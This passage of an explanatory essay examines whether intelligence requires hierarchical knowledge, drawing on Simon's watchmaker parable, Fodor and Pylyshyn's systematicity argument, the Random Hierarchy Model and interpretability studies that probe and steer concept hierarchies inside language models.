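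The experiment used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and the relative importance of text and recipes may differ in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection of text matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while many changes to recipes matter because they keep very large training runs from failing. They did not study reinforcement learning, which they consider the source of many recent gains. Such gaps may help explain why relaxing certain assumptions can change some estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

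### What a controlled comparison would need

To separate the five factors fully, a developer would have to vary each of them while holding the others fixed. Two settings for each factor give 32 combinations, but these require only four pretraining runs, one for each combination of model size and data mixture. Applying two kinds of reinforcement learning to each pretrained model makes eight finished models. Inference compute and tools can be varied without further training, so each finished model can take the tests four times. Using ten random seeds per combination would raise the number of pretraining runs to 40, which developers can afford for small models but not for frontier models.

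The tests would have to use new problems and give every model the same budget of tokens or money, and would preferably be repeated at several budgets. The developer would also need to record which practice tasks each model had seen, in case some resembled the test.

Partial comparisons are much cheaper. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic could train two copies of the pretrained model for the same number of steps, one with security tasks and the other with ordinary programming tasks in their place. If the second copy was nearly as good at security, that would support Anthropic's account. Training a smaller model on the same security tasks would show whether the larger one was needed. Outside researchers can already try that on open models, but only Anthropic can run the comparison on Mythos Preview.

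## Arguments that intelligence requires hierarchical knowledge

Critics of the scaling hypothesis expect larger models to still lack something that size alone cannot supply. One long-standing candidate is hierarchical knowledge, which is organised in levels, with small pieces making up larger ones. If intelligence requires this hierarchy, scale is sufficient only if training a large enough model produces it.

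The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, defined a hierarchy as a system made of subsystems that are themselves made of subsystems, down to some lowest level. No subsystem has to control another. For example, a book is a hierarchy of chapters, sections, paragraphs, sentences and words. The physicist Ross McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, prefers the term "strata" because "hierarchy" might suggest that some levels matter more than others.

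### Where the hierarchy is, and what it is for

Hierarchy in the data means the material has levels, such as phrases inside phrases in a sentence. What counts as a level depends on the material. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), researchers often model text with grammars, and some model images with fractals, which repeat the same shape at ever smaller sizes. Hierarchy in the representation means a model's internal patterns mirror such levels, for instance by treating "the old dog" as a unit within a sentence. Hierarchy in the architecture means engineers built the network with separate levels that work at different speeds or degrees of detail.

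A system can have hierarchy in its content, its representations or its architecture without having it in the others. A traveller's phrase book contains sentences with nested phrases but stores them as a flat list. A network without separate modules might still learn a nested representation. Researchers can look for that representation inside the network or test its role by disrupting it.

People who say that intelligence requires hierarchical knowledge may mean that a system without it cannot do certain tasks, that it cannot learn them from a realistic amount of data, or that it would not deserve to be called intelligent however well it did them. If such a system does the tasks well, the first claim is false. The second is false only if the system also learned them from a realistic amount of data. Whether the system's performance bears on the third depends on what "intelligent" means.

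### Simon's watchmakers

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the watchmaker has to put down the unfinished piece, and it falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch. Each of Hora's watches takes 111 assemblies of ten pieces each (100 + 10 + 1).

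Suppose the phone rings with probability p while a watchmaker is adding a part. The average number of steps needed to add n parts in a row without interruption is

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

Tempus needs n = 1,000 once per watch, and Hora needs n = 10 for each of the 111 assemblies.

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps per watch for Tempus | Steps per watch for Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 |
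| 0.1% | about 1,720 | about 1,116 |
| 1% | about 2.3 million | about 1,174 |

With a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus finishes a watch in only about one attempt in 23,000, and takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon estimated 4,000 times because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although a successful attempt takes ten.

If the phone never rings, Tempus is slightly faster. Hora's method helps because it protects finished work when the phone rings, and the finished watches are equally good. The parable therefore concerns how complex systems get built, and it gives no reason to think that a flat system works any worse once built. Simon used it to argue that nature is full of hierarchies because, among complex forms, they are the ones that have had time to evolve.

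Simon extended the idea to problem solving using the example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in total. The clicks preserve partial progress, as Hora's stable units do.

Neural networks can also lose partial progress, as Huang and colleagues' narrow networks did on rare tasks. Extra width protected the progress in that case, so hierarchy is not the only remedy.

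Simon also cautioned that hierarchies may seem more common than they are, because complex systems without levels may be too hard for people to describe. Similarly, people who look inside a neural network may find only the parts that are easy to describe.

### Building thoughts out of parts

A second argument starts from the way people combine ideas. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the mind must build its thoughts out of reusable parts. People can understand any number of new sentences, a property called productivity. Their abilities also come in groups, a property called systematicity. For example, English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from a phrase book could easily understand only one of the two, because memorising one entry teaches nothing about the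 others. If a mind instead represents the sentence as a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, swapping the two noun phrases takes no extra learning.

Combining parts also saves a great deal of space. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, one can make 1,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 million, sentences of the form "John loves Mary". A system that combines parts can store the 1,100 words and a rule instead of an entry for each sentence.

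Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could implement a system of symbols and rules. As *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains, they thought that the network's internal states would then be irrelevant to psychology, much as you can learn little about a program from the wiring of the computer that runs it. They objected that nothing about networks in general makes them systematic, so a theory that treats the mind as a network does not explain systematicity.

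*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the point with a language of only four sentences, for example "a sees a", "a sees b", "b sees a" and "b sees b". A list of the four handles this language perfectly and may be the most efficient way to store it, but it cannot explain why every speaker knows all four sentences rather than just three. The argument is therefore about explaining human minds, and it does not show that a flat system must perform worse than a hierarchical one.

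Large language models have performed better than many critics of neural networks expected. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that these models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in the training text, as in a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. Even with GPT-2, about 67% of generated sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared. People are not perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they judge whether an argument is logically valid partly by what they know about the world, which leads to errors. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the way people combine ideas is no longer good evidence that human minds, unlike neural networks, use symbols.

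Goodale and Mascarenhas are not persuaded. They re-examined a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained in 2023 on many invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". Of 100 new test strings, the network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 25 under none, and 24 under only some. Its training had covered operations that produced between two and eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new versions without any rules of length four, and these could not reliably repeat a disc four times, although their training included both shorter and longer rules. The network seems to have learned a separate rule for each length and no general notion of repetition.

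The result clearly shows that a network can score highly even when its knowledge is a patchwork. It provides little evidence about large language models, because this network was small and could solve only one kind of puzzle. Nobody has tested people on the new strings either, though it would be surprising if they had trouble with "four times".

#### Parts without levels

Even if Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is entirely correct, it does not show that knowledge must be very hierarchical. Representing "John loves the girl" requires combining parts, but with hardly any levels of nesting. Better evidence comes from nested sentences such as "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", where each phrase contains the next.

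Composition can also be entirely flat. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that vision models learned to handle new combinations of familiar concepts when their training data included more varied combinations, but not when it only included more images. Models trained on the more varied data tended to represent an image as a sum of components, as if a red square were "red" plus "square". Uselis and colleagues proved that a model with this structure can generalise perfectly after seeing only a few combinations. Such a sum has no levels, so learning to combine concepts efficiently does not always require a hierarchy.

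#### How much text a learner needs

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) emphasized speed of learning. They argued that a machine that learns as people do needs models of cause and effect, and intuitive theories of physics and psychology. It must also reuse known parts and learn how to learn to pick up new tasks quickly.

People still learn language from far less data than models do. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person learns from 10 million to 100 million words. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much, and models trained on a human-sized amount of text are considerably less capable. So people evidently start with useful assumptions that models lack. Those assumptions need not concern hierarchy, however. Babies also seem to expect objects to persist and events to have causes, and either expectation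 could greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

Engineers don't necessarily have to build the assumptions in, either. The 2025 paper that Lake co-wrote with Griffiths describes how meta-learning, which trains a network on a great many small learning tasks, can give even small networks a bias towards combining familiar parts. A network can then learn simple formal languages from a few examples, although it still needs a lot of training beforehand.

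### Functions and data built in levels

The claim about efficiency has a more exact, mathematical version. Tomaso Poggio and colleagues asked when deep networks, which have many layers, have an advantage over shallow ones, which have only one or two. According to *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023), Poggio's group found that deep networks need far fewer parameters than shallow ones to represent functions built from simpler functions.

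Hierarchy can greatly reduce the size of a function's representation. Suppose a function takes eight digits and returns one. A table covering every possible input has 10⁸ entries. If the function combines the digits in pairs, then the four results in pairs, and then the last two, seven tables of 100 entries each can represent it, for a total of 700 entries. Most functions of eight digits lack this structure, and a deep arrangement does not make their representations smaller. A large enough shallow network could still represent a function that has this structure, so hierarchy here reduces the network size needed but is not required for the task.

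Representing a function is also different from learning it from examples. Cagnetta and colleagues studied learning with an artificial grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model, which turns a class label into a string of symbols. A network must infer the label from the string. In the simplest version, each class can become any of m different pairs of high-level features. Each of those features can become any of m pairs of lower-level features, and so on for L levels, which gives a string of 2^L symbols. The rules are random, except that no pair can come from two different features, so each string belongs to only one class.

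If the feature X can become either "pq" or "rs", then "pq" and "rs" are synonyms, and swapping them never changes the class. A learner that discovers this can replace either pair with X. Doing the same for every pair halves the length of the string, and repeating this L times yields the class label.

For a grammar with n classes, m synonyms per symbol and L levels, deep networks needed about n × m^L training examples. Two-layer networks needed a number proportional to the total number of strings the grammar can produce, n × m^(2^L − 1). The table gives both quantities for eight classes, eight synonyms and eight symbols per level.

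| Levels | Symbols in a string | Examples a deep network needs | Possible strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | about 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | about 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | about 33,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

In this case, an extra level multiplies the deep network's requirement by eight but squares the number of possible strings. Cagnetta and colleagues tested the shallow networks only on two levels, so the claim that these networks struggle with more levels is an extrapolation.

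#### Why the deep networks succeed

The formula for deep networks comes from comparing real differences between classes with sampling noise. Because the rules are random, a given pair of symbols appears slightly more often in some classes than in others. With v symbols per level, this difference is typically 1/√(m^L / (mv)) relative to the average. With P training examples, chance alone produces differences of about 1/√(P / (n × mv)). The real differences become detectable when the two are equal, at P = n × m^L. Synonyms have the same pattern of differences across classes, so a network can start to recognise them at that point.

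The trained networks seem to learn representations that mirror the hierarchy in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues found that after training on about the predicted number of examples, the networks' internal layers no longer responded to swapped synonyms, and higher layers no longer responded to swaps at higher levels of the grammar.

Ordinary networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer do not mirror the grammar's structure, but they also learned the grammar efficiently if they had more layers than it had levels. A matching architecture did not guarantee efficient learning. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained matched networks in a way that barely changes their internal features, the networks again needed exponentially many examples.

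The most telling experiment altered the grammar so that no pair of symbols gave any hint about the class. The data were still hierarchical, and the deep networks still had a matching architecture, but they often did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. Hierarchy therefore speeds up learning when partial progress is detectable.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved part of the result. It shows that a deep network can learn such grammars from roughly m^L examples if its structure matches the tree and it is trained one layer at a time. The proof does not cover training all the layers together, as developers normally do. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples is still a conjecture.

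#### From the grammar to real data

Real data are messier than this grammar, since words are often ambiguous and sentences vary in length. Cagnetta and colleagues still made a rough estimate for a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, the formula gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured how many synonyms the features in photographs have, and the range is wide enough to fit many results.

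A scaling law by itself is not evidence of hierarchy in the data. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* describes work on the same grammar in which a model learns one correlation after another, and its loss falls as a power law. But Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also found scaling laws in transformers that predicted random walks on a network of points. Each step of a random walk depends only on the current point, so there are no phrases within phrases to learn.

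### Intelligence as doing more with less

Krakauer and colleagues, working from complexity science, argue that emergence requires coarse-graining, which means replacing many details with a few variables that still predict what matters. An engineer can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without tracking individual molecules. Simon gave the example of a well-insulated building in which heat moves easily between the cubicles of a room but slowly between rooms. After a few hours, you can predict nearly everything about how the building's temperature will change with one thermometer per room.

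They list five conditions and expect at least some to hold wherever the word "emergent" applies. The table pairs each condition with the evidence from neural networks that they find most suggestive.

| Condition | What it means | Suggestive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description | A model's loss dropped as it acquired an internal structure for syntax |
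| Criticality | The system changes rapidly into a new organisation | The statistics of an image network's weights changed form at a critical size |
| Compression | The system works with a compressed internal description | A model trained on Othello moves formed an internal picture of the board |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks | Some transformers developed units for abstract features |
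| Generalisation | Abilities from one task help with different tasks | Language models extended numerical series from physical systems without extra training |

A sudden jump in a test score meets none of these conditions. Krakauer and colleagues compare it to a computer program that works only after someone adds the last missing piece. The program improves abruptly without reorganising itself.

They also distinguish two routes to complex behaviour. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as water or crystals, simple and nearly identical parts following simple rules produce rich structure. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, the structure comes largely from a rich environment. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model separately to fit an enormous record of human knowledge. A model might therefore give an impressive answer because it has found a compact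 principle, or only because the text already contained the principle's many consequences. On this view, researchers must look inside a knowledge-in system before calling its abilities emergent.

#### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues separate capability from intelligence. A pocket calculator is very capable, but nobody calls it intelligent, because it cannot adapt its method for square roots to a new kind of problem. A good mathematician may be worse at arithmetic than the calculator but can explain more and more with a modest set of ideas. Physicists, for example, have extended the inverse square law from gravity to electricity and sound. Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as doing "more with less", and adding another device for each new problem as doing "more with more". They wrote in 2025 that language models showed emergent capability at best.

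Krakauer and colleagues' strongest example concerns instruction. In research they cite, monkeys and people learned by trial and error which symbols went together in each of two contexts, and the activity of neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, came to reflect the context. People could also reach the same pattern within minutes if somebody explained the task. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. Researchers could test it by comparing a model's internal patterns after a written explanation with those after long training on the same task.

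#### A finding or a definition?

Much of this argument is a matter of definition. If intelligence means economy, then a system that solves problems only by brute force isn't intelligent, however many it solves. The definition is still useful because people care whether a system can cope when circumstances change, and one that reuses a few ideas should cope better.

To apply the definition of intelligence as doing more with less, we must specify which resource to count. At its best, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than a typical successful person on nearly every level of the ARC-AGI-3 games. That is doing more with less if we count actions, but the reverse if we count training text, because such a model has read vastly more than any player. The Navier–Stokes proof, which took some 10,000 agents, also looks like doing more with more, although the idea in a proof can be economical even if the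 search for it was not.

The definition assumes that broad, efficient generalisation depends on compact internal variables, a claim that evidence could refute. The clearest counterexample would be a system that mastered new problems in many fields with little data and computation, but in which careful study found only a large number of unrelated special cases. Simon's doubt would make this result harder to interpret, because the researchers might have missed variables they had no words for. A more practical test is to find the supposed variables, disable them and see whether the system loses its ability to generalise.

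Even if the claim holds, it supports compression more directly than hierarchy. A few variables that summarise billions of parameters form only one level above those parameters. A hierarchy with more levels would require the system to summarise those summaries as well.

### The case for general methods and flat stores

The best-known argument against building structure into AI systems is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of the subject into their systems. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, then overtook those systems. Sutton concluded that researchers should instead build in methods for discovering structure.

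Sutton's advice concerns what engineers should build into a system and leaves open what the system will contain after training. It is compatible with the finding that networks trained on the Random Hierarchy Model formed a representation with levels, even though they received only strings and class labels. It conflicts only with the stronger view that hierarchy will not appear unless somebody designs it in. But even general methods include some built-in structure. The networks that learned the Random Hierarchy Model were deep because people designed them that way, and Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image.

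A more radical objection is that intelligence may not need hierarchy at all, because a large flat store of partial rules could be enough. The Othello model may be an example. Krakauer and colleagues mention a later study which concluded that the model's picture of the board was really a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover some positions and together usually give the right answer. A language model with room for billions of such rules might handle nearly everything people ask of it.

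In the artificial grammar, which has eight classes, a label takes 3 bits. A flat store of the labels of all eight-symbol strings would take about 50 million bits, or 25 million parameters at 2 bits each, which is a small model by current standards. For 16-symbol strings, it would take about 420 trillion parameters. Scale can therefore replace hierarchy when there are few levels, but the number of parameters needed soon becomes impossibly large as levels are added.

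Partial rules need far fewer entries than a full list, but they are less exact. In an eight-symbol string, knowing one pair of symbols typically shifts the probability of a class by about a third, for example from 12.5% to 17%. Combining the evidence from all four pairs would beat guessing but would not often determine the class. Rules that cover half a string can determine it. A table of 4,096 entries can reduce each half to a single feature, and another 64 entries give the class for every pair of features. But the second table works on the output of the first, so the rules are no longer flat.

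## Looking for hierarchies of concepts inside language models

A model that answers well might store its knowledge in levels or as a large flat collection. Researchers often can't tell which from its answers, so they examine the numbers inside it. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token it reads, and every layer updates that vector. At the end, the model compares its final vector with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding vector. It does this by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The higher the dot product, the more probable the token. Two vectors are perpendicular if their dot product is zero.

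A probe is a small formula that researchers fit to these vectors to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe works on new examples, the vectors contain the information, but the model may never use it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the answer changes. To show that an ability requires the information, they also have to remove it and check whether the ability disappears.

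### Sentence trees in 2019

The first well-known search for a whole tree concerned grammar. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the word "was" belongs with "chef", although "store" is right next to it. In a standard diagram of the sentence, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a linear transformation B that makes distances between vectors match distances in the tree:

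‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's vectors for the two words. The distance is squared because of Pythagoras' theorem. If every link in the tree is a step of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction, two words four links apart are at a distance of 2, so the squared distance is 4, the same as the number of links.

Hewitt and Manning found such transformations for the language models ELMo and BERT, but not for simpler baselines. They scored the result by joining each sentence's words into a tree using the shortest distances and counting the correct links. Oliver's Notes reports scores of 79.8% for the smaller version of BERT and 82.5% for the larger.

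Such scores depend on the probe as well as the model. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* reports that a more traditional parser with an equally simple formula scored 11.1 points higher in English. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the blog post that accompanied the original paper, also acknowledges that a probe can show only that a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract.

### A bird as an animal plus something else

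Concepts form another kind of tree, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. WordNet, a hand-built database, arranges English nouns and verbs this way. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) starts from the requirement that adding a vector for "animal" to the model's final vector should make animal words more probable without changing the relative probabilities of bird and mammal words.

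Adding a vector v changes the logarithm of the ratio between two words' probabilities by v · (g₁ − g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the words' unembedding vectors. For "owl" and "dog" this change has to be zero, so both words must have the same dot product with the animal vector. It follows that the difference between the bird vector and the animal vector is perpendicular to the animal vector:

bird = animal + what distinguishes birds from other animals

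Suppose the vector for animal is (2, 0, 0), bird is (2, 1, 0) and mammal is (2, 0, 1). Bird and mammal then have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share the animal part. Moving from bird to mammal leaves that part unchanged.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, using 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. They whitened the unembedding vectors, rescaling them so that the vocabulary spread equally in every direction, and then estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. On a scale where members of the concept should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out 30% scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored close to 0.

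In Gemma, adding the difference between "animal" and "plant" multiplied the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170 on average. The odds of a mammal word over a reptile word hardly changed on average, though they did shift for individual pairs of words. These figures follow from arithmetic on the output layer and are the same for any input text. They don't show that earlier layers use the hierarchy.

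#### Could the right angles be an accident?

Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 numbers each, and in so many dimensions almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity typically differs from zero by about 1/√2,048, or 0.02. A critical blog post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, produced similar pictures with nonsense categories, and even with random vectors that didn't come from a trained model.

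Grouping words into a category can create a right angle even when the words have nothing in common. Suppose "dog", "sandwich" and "running" have perpendicular vectors a, b and c of length 1, and the vector for their category is the average, m = (a + b + c)/3. The dot product of m with a is 1/3, and so is the dot product of m with itself. The difference between "dog" and the category, a − m, is therefore perpendicular to m.

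Park accepted that the first version of the paper lacked controls and added several. One paired each concept with a random parent. If "bird" and an unrelated concept are perpendicular and equally long, the difference between them has a cosine of about −0.7 with the unrelated concept. The cosines were far from zero for the random pairs and close to zero for the real ones, so high dimensions alone can't explain the result. Another control selected the 70% of words separately for parent and child, which broke the overlap that creates right angles in nonsense categories. The cosine then moved to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones.

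The second control is more important. It shows that the geometry reflects the words' meanings, but also that much of the original pattern would have appeared without those meanings.

### Following the hierarchy through the layers

Park's method covers only the output layer and single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to earlier layers and to multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth", with a method called linear hierarchical encoding.

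In a text such as "Tokyo is part of Japan", the researchers took the vector for "Tokyo" from an earlier layer and the vector for "Japan" from a later one. They approximated the model's computation between the two with a linear formula, averaged over many examples. Running the formula backwards gave a direction in the earlier layer for each parent, such as "part of Japan". They did this for locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, with a separate formula for each level of each hierarchy. They then tested the formulas on held-out branches. For example, they fitted the location formulas on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

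The first test was whether the directions identified the right parent from the child's vector. The second was whether they could change the model's answer. For Paris, the researchers subtracted the direction for "part of France", added the one for "part of Germany" and checked whether Germany became more probable than France. The table averages the results over the five domains and includes only facts that all four models already got right.

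| Model | Parameters | Correct parent identified | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 85% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 76% | 49% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 82% | 41% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 78% | 30% |

These results are well beyond chance. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parents' labels at test time, accuracy fell below 2% in every model. On a larger set of questions for Llama 3.1, the extracted directions changed 56% of answers as intended, while random directions of the same length changed 0.14%. So at least some of the information affects the models' answers. But a successful probe isn't enough to show that a model uses the information it finds, as the gap between the two columns shows, especially for the larger Qwen3. For research topics, the directions identified the parent in more than half of cases in every model but changed at most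 19% of answers.

The models seem to store the hierarchies for different domains largely separately, rather than in one general-purpose tree. A formula fitted to one domain could often identify parents in another, but it was much worse at changing the models' answers there. The directions that affected answers lay in largely different parts of the vector space for different domains, although they were arranged similarly within each part.

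#### Moving a city to another continent

If the levels of a hierarchy are connected inside a model, changing a city's country should also change its continent to match. In one successful case, Sakata and colleagues changed only the country of Tiberias, from Israel to Morocco. When they asked about its region and continent, Llama 3.1 ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia.

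Among edits that should have changed all three levels, the model ranked the new country above the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. If the model inferred the continent from the country, the continent should have changed no more often than the country. The figures fit better with separate links from the city to each level, though some edits may have pointed to the wrong country on the right continent. When the old and new countries shared a continent, the model kept the right continent 85% of the time, so the edits were not simply scrambling its geography.

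### How word counts can produce a tree

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the geometry that Park found. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. For each pair of words, they compared P₁₂, the probability of finding the two together, with P₁P₂, the probability expected if the words occurred independently:

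M = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (½(P₁₂ + P₁P₂))

M is zero for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts, and it can't exceed 2. In English Wikipedia, its average fell roughly exponentially with the number of links d between two words in WordNet:

M ≈ 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

One example is a seven-word tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". The table gives the values from the fitted curve.

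| Links apart | Example | M | Frequency compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird and bird | 1.97 | about 120 times |
| 1 | bird and animal | 0.57 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | bird and fish | 0.17 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | bird and plant | 0.05 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird and flower | 0.01 | 1.01 times |

These values fill a grid with one row and one column for each of the seven words. An eigenvector of the grid is a list of seven numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the grid, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the multiplication scales it. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues capture the main patterns in the grid.

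The split between "flower" and "tree" is the easiest to work out. It assigns +1 to "flower", −1 to "tree" and 0 to every other word. Multiplying this list by the grid gives 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80 for "flower" and −1.80 for "tree". Every other word gets 0 because it is equally far from "flower" and "tree", so their contributions cancel. The list is therefore an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.80, and so is the matching list for "bird" and "fish".

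The split between plants and animals has a larger eigenvalue because more words reinforce it. "Plant" gets 1.97 from itself and loses 0.17 to "animal", as before, but it also gains from "flower" and "tree", which are on the same side of the split. The next table gives the four leading eigenvectors, each scaled so that its largest number is 1.

| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
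|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first eigenvector gives all the words the same sign, and its values differ only by level. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two make the finer splits. Nava and Wyart prove that broad splits come before narrow ones in any regular tree of this kind, as long as M is positive and falls with distance. The order is less reliable in real text, where the counts are noisy. In this example, a fifth eigenvector, which separates words only by level, has an eigenvalue of about 1.72, so a little noise could mix it with the finer splits.

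#### From the grid to a language model

Word2vec, a 2013 method, gives each word one fixed vector, and its results are approximately the leading eigenvectors of such a grid. Its vectors should therefore separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish. Nava and Wyart tested this on thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet, comparing the leading eigenvectors of the real vectors with the predicted ones. For both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, the match was much better than for shuffled words.

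They also built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone and repeated Park's test on them. The difference between a child and its parent was again nearly perpendicular to the parent. The calculation uses only how often pairs of words appear together, with no information about categories or what a model should be able to do with them. Finding Park's geometry in a model is therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. The data have levels, in the sense used earlier, and word counts are enough to carry them into the representation.

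This doesn't rule out such a mechanism elsewhere in the model. The theory covers fixed vectors for words with one clear meaning, whereas a transformer adjusts its vectors to the context. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and a small Llama model, the predicted pattern was much weaker, though still above chance. Nava and Wyart tested only one layer in each model and used single words such as "Cat" as input, so a better-chosen layer or a full sentence might show a stronger pattern.

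The theory also doesn't explain how Sakata's edits changed the models' answers, though word statistics may be part of the explanation here too. Text about Tokyo often mentions both Japan and Asia, so a model could learn to link Tokyo with each one separately without learning that Japan is in Asia.

### Features that split

The methods described so far look for categories that people chose in advance, but a sparse autoencoder finds its own. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, ideally stands for one feature of the text, such as a topic or a style.

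When researchers enlarge the dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several finer ones, which looks like a tree of concepts growing new branches. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested for this splitting with an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. In autoencoders for Gemma models, "starts with L" split into separate latents for the capital and lowercase letter. To detect a split, the researchers predicted the first letter from the single best latent and then from the best two. The second latent improved the prediction a great deal for L but made little difference for N.

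Feature splitting is weak evidence that the model itself has levels of concepts, because how far a feature splits depends on settings the researchers choose. For example, splitting happened more often when they allowed fewer latents to be active at once.

A more serious problem, absorption, arises when one feature implies another. An autoencoder could rebuild the vector for a "lion" token from two latents, "lion" and "starts with L". But because every "lion" token starts with L, it could also encode the L in the "lion" latent and use only that one. Training rewards using few latents, so it favours the second solution. The "starts with L" latent then stays off for "lion", and anyone reading the dictionary would wrongly conclude that the model didn't represent the word's first letter. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active latents,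 so enlarging the dictionary doesn't solve the problem.

The method is most likely to mislead in hierarchies, because narrower concepts imply broader ones, as "bird" implies "animal". Park and colleagues suggest looking for one direction for "animal" and another for what distinguishes birds from other animals. These two directions are perpendicular, so they should be easier to separate than those for "animal" and "bird".

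### Does the structure sharpen with size?

If larger models organised concepts more clearly, that might help explain why they gain new abilities, but there is little evidence that they do. The larger BERT has about three times as many parameters as the smaller one and scored 2.7 points higher on sentence trees. Park and colleagues got largely similar results from Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. In Sakata's experiments, the larger model of each family did worse on both tests, and Qwen3 14B was the hardest to steer. That could be because larger models store these facts in ways a linear formula captures less well, rather than because they are less organised.

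The basic geometry does not require a large model. Nava and Wyart computed their word2vec-style vectors from Wikipedia on one Apple computer, without training a language model. An ability that appears only in large models must therefore depend on more than this arrangement of words.

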